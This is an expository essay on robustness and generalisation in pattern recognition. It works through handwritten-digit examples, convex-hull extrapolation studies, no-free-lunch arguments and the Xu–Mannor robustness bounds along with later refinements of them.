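# Robust pattern recognition and whether generalisation requires robustness to novel inputs

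## What "generalisation" and "robustness" mean

Pattern recognition is the task of sorting inputs, such as images, sounds or passages of text, into categories. Most systems today learn to do this from examples. People label past cases with the right answers, an algorithm searches for a rule that fits them, and the system uses that rule to predict the answers for unlabelled cases. This rule is called a predictor, or a classifier when its answers are categories.

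Researchers use "generalise" and "robust" in several ways, and whether a predictor that generalises must be robust to novel inputs depends a good deal on which meanings are intended. One reason to think it must is that each new case differs in some respect from every case in the collection, so a predictor that works on new cases seems to cope with novelty.

### A classifier for handwritten digits

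One example of pattern recognition is a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a small grey image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and the correct digit for an image is called its label. The task is close to finished by the usual measure, accuracy. The survey *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) reports that neural networks easily exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

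The training data are n labelled images, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). A loss function l scores each answer against the label, and for digits the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two averages of this loss matter for a classifier f:

- Training error is the average loss on the training data: (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).
- Expected error is the average loss over everything that the source of the data could produce: E[l(f(x), y)].

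*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines the expected error as the error a model would have on an infinite stream of further examples from the same source as its training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows the full probability distribution of, for example, handwritten digits. The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. Overfitting means fitting the training data more closely than the distribution they come from, and it usually shows up as a low training error with a much higher expected error.

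Suppose a program stores every training image with its label and guesses at random on any other image. Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on nine out of ten new images, so the gap is about 90 percentage points. The textbook's example is a student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers and may be unable to answer new questions.

### One source for old and new cases

Nearly all the standard theory assumes that training and test cases are drawn independently from one probability distribution, or are "independent and identically distributed" (IID). For the digit reader, "identically distributed" means that the same mix of writers, pens and scanners produces the training and test images. "Independent" means that one image carries no information about the next. A batch of a hundred digits written by one person would break independence.

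The assumption makes past cases relevant to future ones. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if training data come from a distribution P and new cases from a different distribution Q, generalising from one to the other requires strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. The assumption also makes the expected error measurable. The developers hold back some labelled images as a test set and run the classifier on them only after finishing it. Because these images played no part in choosing the classifier, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the expected error. With 10,000 test images and a true error of 1%, the typical sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. The training images don't give an unbiased estimate because the algorithm chose the classifier to fit them, and neither does the test set once people use it to choose between classifiers.

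Even when old and new images come from exactly the same source, as assumed, the memorising program still has a gap of 90 points. The assumption is also hard to check. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe that testing it statistically on high-dimensional data takes vast data sets and computing resources, so people mostly justify it from knowledge of the subject.

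### A small gap is not high accuracy

A classifier that answers "3" to everything is wrong on roughly 90% of both training images and new ones, because about a tenth of all digits are 3s. With 10,000 training images, the two error rates typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points, which is sampling noise. This classifier has almost no generalisation gap, but it is useless. Its expected error equals that of the memorising program, whose gap is about as large as possible on this task.

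Real systems show the same separation in milder form. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, tested twelve published classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. He compared their accuracy on the training images with their accuracy on a new test set that other researchers had later assembled by the original procedure. GoogLeNet had the smallest gap, 19.6 percentage points, and classified 57.9% of the new photographs correctly. A version of MobileNet had the largest gap, 32.6 points, but classified 60.5% correctly, so choosing between them by the gap alone would have meant picking the less accurate network. From AlexNet, the earliest and weakest network in the comparison, to the best one, accuracy on the new photographs rose from 43.5% to 67.5%, while the gap fell only from 29.8 points to 28.2.

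These drops may not be generalisation gaps in the strict sense. Rohlfs's survey interprets them as overfitting, which presumes that the new photographs come from the same source as the old. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites an earlier experiment of the same design, on a different photo collection, as evidence that even a very small change of distribution can cause a large loss of accuracy. Which interpretation is right depends on whether a careful re-collection counts as the same source.

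"Generalisation" also has wider uses. Rohlfs lists generalisation to new samples, distributions, domains, tasks, modalities and "scopes", by which he means complex applications that need an understanding of meaning. A digit reader generalises across samples when it reads further images from the same source, across domains when it reads numerals painted on doors, and across modalities when parts of it help to recognise spoken numbers. In learning theory, "generalisation" alone normally means generalisation across samples, and this report uses it that way from here on.

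### Signal, nuisance and spurious features

A classifier answers on the basis of features, which are properties of the input. Three kinds need separate names.

A signal feature determines the right answer under every condition considered. For digits, this is the arrangement of the strokes. A nuisance feature, such as the darkness of the ink or the position of the digit in the frame, is irrelevant to the right answer. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. For example, if all the 7s in the training data were written on lined paper and the other digits on blank paper, faint background lines would predict "7" very well in that data, but they would be missing from a 7 written on a blank sheet.

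Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the standard example of a model that has learned from photographs that grass predicts "cow". Freiesleben and Grote cite a medical example, in which a model for diagnosing pneumonia succeeded partly by using confounding details such as hooks at the edges of the X-ray images.

A classifier can rely on spurious features and still generalise, which is a problem for the claim that generalisation requires robustness. As long as new images come from the source with the lined paper, the lines will still predict the digit, and a held-out test set from that source will never reveal that the classifier relies on them. Whether a feature is predictive "under every condition considered" also depends on which conditions are included. In some countries people write a 1 with a long upstroke that readers elsewhere take for a 7, so stroke shape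 identifies the digit more reliably within one country than across several.

### Four senses of robustness

**Similar loss on similar inputs.** *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) starts from the idea that a test case close to a training case should have a similar loss. It makes this exact by dividing the space of all possible labelled cases into K cells, without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a new case z falls in the same cell as a training case s, the losses on z and s differ by at most ε. The loss on a new 4 with a slightly longer stem than a training 4 should then be close to the loss on that training 4. One of the paper's examples is a classifier with a margin, whose output stays the same within some distance γ of each training image. If each cell is narrower than γ and holds only one label, ε is zero.

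This property, local robustness, limits how much the loss can change but doesn't require the answer to be right. A classifier that always answers "3" satisfies it perfectly when there are ten cells, one per digit, because the loss is constant within each cell. Local robustness also doesn't constrain the loss in cells that contain no training case. Xu and Mannor distinguish it from stability, an older idea in learning theory, which requires that removing one case from the training data leave the learned rule nearly unchanged.

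**Adversarial robustness** means classifying an input correctly even under the worst small change to it. A classifier is robust at an image x with correct label y if it outputs y for x + δ, for every change δ no larger than a chosen size r. It is not robust if, for example, someone can alter the pixels of a 4 by carefully chosen amounts, too small to notice, so that the classifier outputs 9. The requirement applies to new images as well as training images. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses intent to distinguish deliberate manipulation from sensor noise, image compression, lighting and weather. The worst-case definition does not depend on intent, because a classifier that withstands every change of size r also withstands accidental changes of that size.

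**Kept accuracy under changed conditions** is measured by average accuracy on cases from a new source, so individual failures are tolerable. For example, the office may buy a new scanner, or its customers may start using felt-tip pens. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the old source. Shifted accuracy, which papers usually call out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy on cases from a different source. Any difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) distinguishes several forms. The inputs may change, as with the felt-tip pens (covariate shift). The frequency of the answers may change, as when a new district has many house numbers with a 9 in them (prior probability shift). Or the right answer for a given input may change, as it can when the long-stroked 1 is read in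 another country (concept shift). Freiesleben and Grote describe a failure under changed conditions in a field study in Thailand, where a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists could not grade many eye images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

**Recognition of unknown classes.** Open-set recognition is the ability to classify inputs of known classes while marking everything else as unknown. Zhang and colleagues imagine a system that reads the ten digits perfectly but, given a picture of an apple, returns a 6 with high confidence. They also reproduce patterns that are meaningless to humans but that a network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) treats new classes as a "semantic" form of distribution shift, alongside covariate shift. This grouping is defensible as probability theory, but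 the two kinds of shift require opposite behaviour. A program should still classify a 4 as a 4 when the scanner changes, but it should not assign any digit to an apple.

The constant classifier shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. It labels every image a 3, so it is fully locally robust, but it is right only when the image is a 3, whether or not the image has been altered. Its accuracy stays near 10% on any scanner, provided the mix of digits stays the same, and it labels the apple a 3.

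### Faults in the training data

Statistics has a much older use of "robust", which concerns the data that go into an estimate. If a clerk recording the heights of digits misplaces one decimal point, the mean may jump while the median hardly moves, so the median is the robust choice in this sense. Machine learning has adopted such methods directly. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) mentions outlier-resistant estimates of means and covariances as a component of clustering, the grouping of similar cases.

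For the digit reader, the corresponding fault would be a batch of 4s labelled as 9s. The program could then misread an entirely ordinary image. Zhang and colleagues quote figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network reached 93% accuracy after training on clean data but 72% when 30% of the data were noisy, a drop that did not require novel test photographs. A method built to tolerate the noise brought accuracy back to 91%.

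Attackers can also corrupt training data, which is called data poisoning. Freiesleben and Grote count it under adversarial robustness but set it aside because they are interested in what changes after training. Data poisoning is also separate from the question of novel inputs, because robustness to bad training data is a different property from robustness to unfamiliar cases.

### Three assumptions and many definitions

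Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that robust pattern recognition had no clear definition. Their own proposal begins with three assumptions that most systems make without saying so. Under the closed-world assumption, every input belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. The second is the IID assumption. The third says that the training data are clean and plentiful: correctly labelled, and numerous enough to cover the variations that matter. Robustness is then the ability to keep up performance when these assumptions stop holding. (The review further divides the open world by what is known and unknown in it.)

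To show how earlier researchers had used the word, the review collects thirteen studies from 1992 to 2018 with "robust" or "robustness" in their titles and notes what each one meant by it. Sorted by the assumption at stake, the definitions look like this:

| Assumption at stake | What "robust" meant, by year of study |
|---|---|
| Closed world | Discovery of new classes and rejection of outliers (2003); adversarial attack (2017); adversarial and random noise (2017) |
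| Independent, identically distributed data | Heterogeneous sources (1992); environmental differences (1996); mismatch between training and test conditions (1999); imprecise and changing environments (2001); difference in distribution (2014) |
| Clean and plentiful data | Small samples and distorted samples (1996); clutter and learning from few examples (2007); noise corruption, occlusion and outliers (2011); few training data (2011); outliers, feature noise and label noise (2018) |

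The definitions in the list vary within every period. Of two studies from 1996, one concerns small and distorted samples and the other concerns differences in environment. A system could meet the 2003 definition by rejecting apples and still fail the 1999 definition when used with a new scanner.

The three headings are useful, but some problems do not fit them neatly. Adversarial attacks come under the closed world because they exploit regions near class boundaries that the training data never covered, but a 4 with a few altered pixels still belongs to a class on the list. Freiesleben and Grote class these attacks as a change in the distribution of inputs, which seems more natural. The third heading combines two different problems. Mislabelled examples are the statisticians' problem, whereas a shortage of examples concerns novel inputs, because the fewer variations the training data cover,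 the more of them will be new in use.

Later surveys have lengthened the list. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications and found eight concepts of robustness, including missing data, label noise, imbalanced classes, changes of population and adversarial attacks. Accidental disturbance of the input was the most common, at 27% of the applications they counted. Unknown classes are not a separate concept among the eight. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a working definition for text systems that covers paraphrases, incomplete information, variations in instructions, distribution shift and deliberate manipulation. An editorial by An, Zhao and Du (2026), *Robust machine learning*, lists noisy data, distribution shift and open-world inputs, which correspond closely to the three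 assumptions.

Freiesleben and Grote think that one structure underlies this variety. On their account, a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that may change, a domain of changes that count, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. For example, "the digit reader is robust" is too vague to test, but we can test whether its accuracy falls by no more than two points when the office switches between five specified scanners. The domain matters most for the question of novel inputs because, as they note, every model performs worse under some conditions, so no model is robust to novelty in general.

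Freiesleben and Grote also argue that generalisation under IID conditions is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Robust Processing and Learning* reaches a similar result by definition, since it requires a robust scheme to control both the in-distribution error and the additional error under a changed distribution. Freiesleben and Grote's own definition does not quite make generalisation necessary, because a model with 10% accuracy on all five scanners is perfectly stable. They allow for this by saying that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model generalises well enough. Even if robustness does require generalisation, the converse claim that a predictor which generalises must already be robust needs a separate argument.

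## The argument that learned patterns must tolerate new information

An argument for that converse claim starts from what people use predictors for. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. People want a predictor for cases whose answers they have not already stored.
2. Every such case contains information that was absent from training.
3. A pattern that applies only when everything matches a training case never applies to a new case.
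4. So a useful pattern must tolerate new information.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and no author appears to have published all of it. The closest statement comes from psychology. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan observe that we "never confront exactly the same situation twice". They infer that past learning can guide us only as far as the similarity between the old and new situations justifies.

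Their inference limits tolerance, which line 4 does not, and Shepard's theory quantifies the limit. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. It can conclude that the berry belongs to some region of similar things with the same effect, but it doesn't know the region's size or shape. Averaging over all the regions that could contain the berry gives the probability that another berry is also poisonous. This probability falls roughly exponentially with the dissimilarity between the two berries, almost regardless of which region sizes the animal thought likely beforehand. The derivation assumes that things come in kinds whose members share their effects, an assumption that the four steps above do not make.

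### A lookup table as the test case

A lookup table stores each training input with its answer and returns that answer only when exactly the same input comes back. MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so with 256 grey levels there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images, and the training set holds tens of thousands. Dive into Deep Learning observes that even the largest collections contain a vanishingly small fraction of all possible megapixel images. A second scan of the same handwritten 4 would differ from the first in a few pixels, so the table would have no entry for it, which is the failure Premise 3 describes.

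A small change to the table exposes a weakness in the argument. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a classifier that returns the stored label for any stored input and one fixed label for everything else. Like the memorising program that guesses at random, it gives an answer for every new image and is right about a tenth of the time. This table would count as tolerant if "tolerate" only meant "still give an answer". The word has to mean something like "still give a good answer", but premises 1 to 3 are only about whether a pattern applies.

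Some inputs recur exactly, and a lookup table handles those well. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases* (2006), Roos, Grünwald and colleagues counted repeated inputs in 17 public data sets and found none in eight of them. A set of letter images described by numerical features had 1,332 repeats among 20,000 cases, and one breast cancer set had 236 among 699. Even continuous quantities can produce repeats, because people round or truncate the values they record.

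Roos and colleagues therefore distinguish the ordinary expected error, which counts all cases from the source, from the off-training-set error, which counts only cases whose inputs do not appear in the training data. Let p be the probability that the next case repeats a training input. The off-training-set error is then at most the expected error divided by (1 − p). If the expected error is 1% and p is 5%, the off-training-set error is at most about 1.05%, so repeats lower the expected error only slightly. The value of p is unknown, but the number of repeats in the data gives an upper bound on it. For a data set of 5,000 waveforms without repeats, the bound is 3.5% at 95% confidence. For the letters it is 65%, which is too loose to be much use. Where repeats are rare, good accuracy on new cases overall implies good accuracy on those whose inputs were not in the training data.

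### Are new images mixtures of old ones?

Premise 2 is true of digits in the trivial sense that some pixels always differ. One could reply that a new image might still be a mixture of the training images and so contain nothing new. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this idea by checking whether new images fall inside the convex hull of the training set.

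The convex hull of points x₁ to x_N is the set of all their weighted averages, Σ αᵢxᵢ, where no weight αᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For images, it contains every picture that one can make by fading training images into one another. Balestriero and colleagues say that a model interpolates on a new case inside the hull and extrapolates on one outside it. (Papers also use "interpolation" for exact fit to the training data, which is a separate matter.)

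In high dimensions, a new point is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of a random sample unless the sample is extremely large. The paper quotes a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, it would be about 10¹¹⁵.

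Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured the share of test images inside the hull. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features that ResNet18, a standard network, computes after training on ImageNet.

| Image collection | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000 training images) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (50,000 training images) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
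| ImageNet (1 million training images) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With only 30 features, a million training photographs enclose 1% of the test photographs. The formula for the ball would put the threshold for 30 dimensions at about 1,100 points, so it is a poor guide to real features at this size. (It is a result about the limit of large d, so the measurements do not contradict it.)

Balestriero and colleagues found that, for artificial data lying along a single curve, the number of points needed to fill the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bent. The hull may therefore be hard to fill even if images vary in only a few ways, such as slant and thickness for a digit. They conclude that in more than 100 dimensions a new case almost never falls inside the hull. Since current models classify such cases well, they also conclude that position relative to the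 hull is a bad indicator of how well a model generalises.

So premise 2 still holds despite the reply, since new images are generally not mixtures of old ones in these coordinates. But a point can lie outside the hull and still be close to it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull in pixel space. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Two training images were 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest pair were 701 apart. Random points would lie much farther from the hull. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation "within the scope" of the training set and distinguishes it from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in a liver scan.

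In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) point out that a case just outside the convex hull of the training data but near known points can be easier than one inside it where training points are sparse. They still expect cases outside the hull to be harder in most practical settings. When the features outnumber the training cases, they add, a new point will almost never fall inside the hull, so checking whether it does is no longer informative. Across 109 data sets, they found only weak associations between a data set's dimensionality and how well models generalised on it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving the hull is itself a serious problem.

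A more direct challenge concerns the choice of coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained digit and photo classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units. A second network then compressed the 128 values into a few numbers and reconstructed the original values from them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the classifier to work as well as before, and in that compressed space nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, only about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did.

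Balestriero and colleagues had given a reason to distrust compressed spaces. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and applied eight common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the resulting pictures, many corners appeared to lie among the others. Something similar could have happened in Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed space. But the classifier kept its accuracy there, so the compression seems to have preserved the information needed for classification. It is probably safest to say that an image is "inside the hull" only relative to a choice of coordinates.

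Premise 2 is true but weak, and its weakness matters more for the argument. Under this premise, a few noisy pixels and a picture of an apple both count equally as information absent from training. Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest that the amount of novelty matters a good deal, and that the kind matters too.

### Ignoring, using and refusing

"Tolerate" in line 4 could mean that the predictor ignores the new information, uses it, or detects it and gives no answer. The predictor can do only one of these in any single case, and each is sometimes a mistake.

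Whether a model should ignore new information depends on whether that information is relevant. A model identifying a cow on a beach should ignore the sand, which is new but irrelevant. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) notes that a model that relies on grass fails in this case. But if someone who knows one edible mushroom finds another that looks the same except for a ring on the stem, they should not ignore the ring if it marks a poisonous species.

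The same paper gives an example in which whether a model should use a feature depends on where the model will be used. In a coloured version of MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does in the training data, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in the test data. A model that ignores colour does better on the test data but is less accurate on the training sources. If the model were only ever used on images from those sources, using colour would be better.

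Using new information is often right when the information is a quantity. Suppose a hospital doses a drug at 5 mg per kilogram, a rule fitted to patients weighing between 50 and 90 kg. For a new patient who weighs 110 kg, the rule gives 550 mg, while treating the patient as if they weighed 90 kg gives 450 mg. If the required dose keeps rising at the same rate above 90 kg, 550 mg is correct. If it levels off at 90 kg, 550 mg is 100 mg too much. The records contain nobody above 90 kg, so they fit both possibilities equally well.

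A model should refuse to answer when none of its available answers fits. Yousefzadeh notes that a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats but no digits, may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. Refusing every image far from the training images would also reject images the model should classify, because changing a cat's background, colour or position can move the image a long way in pixel space while the right answer is still "cat". At its strictest, this rule would refuse every new image, as the plain lookup table does.

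To choose between the three, a predictor needs a way to judge which differences affect the answer. Training cases show which of the differences among them mattered, but the premises so far don't establish whether differences absent from those cases matter.

### The missing premise

A very small problem shows what is missing. Let the inputs be strings of three bits, so that there are eight of them, and let each have the label 0 or 1. The training data give the labels of six inputs, and in all six the label equals the first bit:

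- 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0.
- 100 and 101 have the label 1.

The inputs 110 and 111 remain. One rule that fits the data is "the label is the first bit", which predicts 1 for both. Another is "the label is the first bit, unless the first two bits are both 1, in which case it is 0", which predicts 0 for both. A third makes an exception only for 111, so it predicts 1 for 110 and 0 for 111. The table gives the number of correct predictions under each of the four possible labellings of these two inputs.

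| True labels of 110 and 111 | "First bit" (predicts 1, 1) | Exception for 11 (predicts 0, 0) | Exception for 111 (predicts 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every predictor has an average error of 50% on the two unseen inputs, including a coin toss and a rule that gets all six training labels wrong. Ordinary expected error partly obscures this because it also counts inputs seen in training. If all eight inputs are equally likely, three quarters of new cases repeat a training input, so a rule that fits all six training labels has an average expected error of 12.5%, even though its average off-training-set error is 50%.

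Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) argues that reasoning alone cannot justify a link between fitting the training set and doing well outside it, so anyone who relies on that link in the real world is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe. His 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error outside the training set on as many target functions as B does. This holds even if A is cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on held-back parts of the training data, and B picks the method that did worst. Such results are known as "no free lunch".

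The exact tie depends on counting each answer as right or wrong. For other losses, such as squared error, Wolpert found that some differences between algorithms remain even without any assumptions. In the three-bit problem, for example, always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 on each unseen input, while answering 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average. Answering 0.5 does better because it hedges between the two labels, without any information about which label is correct.

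The underlying problem is much older than machine learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces it to David Hume's problem of induction and Nelson Goodman's "new riddle". Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions disagree about emeralds first examined after that date, much as the rules above disagree about 110. The paper also gives a probabilistic version of the argument. A statistician who avoids all bias might start by treating every possible function from inputs to labels as equally likely. In the three-bit problem there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Six labels rule out all but four, which remain equally likely, so the data give the statistician no information about the labels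 of 110 and 111.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes the theorem's world as one where the labels of different inputs are independent and the target is a lookup table that cannot be compressed, and adds that "no real machine-learning problem lives in this world". Roos and colleagues accept the theorems but think some conclusions drawn from them are too pessimistic. They argue that when inputs rarely repeat, any standard bound on expected error gives a similar bound on off-training-set error.

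Both objections seem correct, and they are compatible with Wolpert's result. Under a typical bound, a rule chosen from a limited set will rarely fit many training cases well and then fail on new ones. When labels are random, this is rare because such a rule hardly ever fits the training cases well. The bound becomes useful when the set does contain a rule that fits, and no theorem guarantees that it will. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), the guarantees of learning theory are relative to a restricted class of hypotheses that the user must supply, and they disappear if the class contains every possible hypothesis. This restriction is usually called an inductive bias.

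The argument therefore needs another premise between lines 3 and 4, that the answers for new cases depend on the answers for training cases in a way that the learning method's bias roughly matches. Shepard's assumption about natural kinds is one such premise. Another is that inputs which differ only slightly usually share a label. These assumptions have worked very well for digits and photographs, but the evidence for them comes from experience of the world, not from the fact that new cases contain new information. The IID assumption does not justify them either, because one can draw three-bit strings independently from a single source and still know nothing about the label of 110.

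### How much tolerance follows

With the extra premise, the argument supports the conclusion that an accurate predictor must tolerate the novelty its own source commonly produces, in the sense of answering correctly despite that novelty or because of it. If a predictor errs on a share e of all cases from its source, and some kind of novelty appears in a share q of them, then it errs on at most e/q of the cases with that novelty. For example, if a digit reader is wrong on 1% of images, and 20% of images have a slant that no training image quite matched, it is wrong on at most 5% of the images with that slant.

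This conclusion is about accuracy and does not follow from a small generalisation gap alone, as the classifier that always answers "3" shows. Xu and Mannor proved that a small gap does require a weaker property, a form of local robustness, but the constant classifier has that too.

The limit e/q is uninformative when the novelty is rarer than the reader's errors. If the novelty appears in only 0.5% of cases, a reader with 1% error could get every one of them wrong. If it never appears in the source, as with images from a scanner that the office has not yet bought, the error rate on the old source sets no limit. Whether the reader can handle the new scanner's images depends on how the two sources are related. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that training for robustness requires choosing a set of possible sources, and that this choice encodes assumptions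 about what the predictor will encounter.

More data from the old source may not help. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* considers pairs of processes that differ in principle but look the same within the range of the training data. The 7s on lined paper are an example, because a rule based on the lines and a rule based on the strokes agree on every image from that source.

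## Similar inputs and the theorem that generalisation needs robustness

In the learning theory paper *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor show that local robustness keeps the generalisation gap small. They also prove a converse, that any algorithm which generalises must be robust, but under a weaker definition of "robust". Whether the converse supports the claim that generalisation requires robustness to novel inputs depends on how much the weaker definition requires.

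### Cells of similar cases

Local robustness, as defined in the first section, divides the possible cases into K cells and requires the loss on any case to be within ε of the loss on a training case in the same cell. The cells must not depend on the training data, though ε may. The condition applies to every possible case in a cell that contains a training case, including images that the source would never produce.

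In Xu and Mannor's example of a classifier with margin γ, ε is zero because any two images in the same cell have the same label and get the same answer. The number of cells depends on the margin. If N pieces narrower than γ cover the space of images, a program that separates 4s from 9s needs K = 2N cells, one for each label in each piece.

Other algorithms qualify with ε above zero. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, cells of width γ give ε = cγ. This covers neural networks with bounded weights and the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Narrower cells make ε smaller but K larger.

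### From similar losses to a small gap

If the n training cases are independent draws from one source and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|expected error − training error| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof starts by assuming that each cell's share of the training data equals its probability under the source. One can then match new cases with training cases from the same cell. The losses in each pair differ by at most ε, so the average losses on new and training cases also differ by at most ε. The proof then accounts for the small differences between shares and probabilities that occur in reality. If a cell has 3% of the probability but only 2% of the training data, the extra 1% of new cases have no matching training cases, and each of them can contribute at most M to the difference.

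The second step limits the total mismatch, Σ|nᵢ/n − pᵢ|, where nᵢ is the number of training cases in cell i and pᵢ is the probability of that cell. By the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, the probability of a total mismatch of λ or more is at most 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2). The factor 2ᴷ appears because K cells form 2ᴷ groups, and each group's share of the training cases has to be close to its probability. Setting 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2) equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the bound. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) reuses the same two steps for predictors that work on graphs.

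If M = 1, K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, then 2K ln 2 is about 1,386 and 2 ln(1/δ) is about 6, so the second term is √(1,392/100,000), or about 0.12. A large-margin classifier with ε = 0 and a training error of 1% would have an expected error of at most about 13%, with 95% confidence. Halving the second term would take four times as much data. The confidence level hardly affects the bound, because nearly all of the 1,392 comes from the number of cells.

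In practice people learn the margin only after training, but the bound requires K to be fixed in advance. Xu and Mannor solve this by proving a version that holds for all values of K at once. In the example, this version raises the second term only from 0.118 to 0.119.

### Too many cells

The second term reaches 1 when K is about 0.72n, and the bound is then uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, K must therefore be below about 43,000. Dividing the brightness of each of the 784 pixels into ten intervals gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells and a second term of about 5 × 10³⁸⁹. Even two intervals per pixel give about 10²³⁶ cells. Coarser cells don't solve the problem, because ε is 1 if a cell contains both a correctly classified training image and a misclassified image.

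Xu and Mannor recognised this weakness and left it as an open problem. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced K by T, the number of cells that contain at least one training case. Their second term is

ζ [(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n],

where ζ is the largest loss of the learned classifier itself. (M had to cover every classifier that the algorithm might have produced.) K now appears only inside a logarithm. The main difficulty was the empty cells, since estimating their probabilities one by one would bring √K back. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead bound their total probability, which is whatever the occupied cells leave over.

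With a million cells, 100,000 training cases and ζ = M = 1, the old term is 3.7, while the new one is about 0.35 if the training cases occupy only 100 of the cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues expect real data to concentrate in few cells, and they prove that if the cell probabilities fall off exponentially or faster, T grows only about as fast as a power of ln n and does not depend on K. They acknowledge the drawback that nobody can compute the bound before collecting the data.

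The improvement is not enough for raw images, because T must be small compared with n/ln K, not just with K. Kawaguchi and colleagues found T to be far smaller than K on MNIST and six other image collections, but this was inevitable, since T can never exceed the number of training images and 60,000 is far smaller than 10⁷⁸⁴. With 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, the new term falls below 1 only if all 60,000 images fit into three cells.

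They also reduced each image to three random weighted averages of its pixels and divided up that smaller space. Fewer than 30 of the 100 cells were occupied. They describe their bound as tighter here too, but the formulas seem to contradict this when the largest loss is 1. For 30 occupied cells, the new term is about 0.16 and the old one about 0.05, because the new one has larger constants. Cells this coarse probably also contain both images that a classifier gets right and images it gets wrong, which would make ε equal to 1 under either bound.

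Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, focus on this problem with ε. ε is a worst case over all occupied cells, so one mixed cell can make the bound useless, and even good classifiers make some mistakes. They claim that no choice of cells avoids this, even for the best possible classifier, when classes overlap, as they do if some people write 1s and 7s identically. That seems too strong, since cells that separate the labels and follow the classifier's boundary would give ε = 0, although nobody can draw such cells before training.

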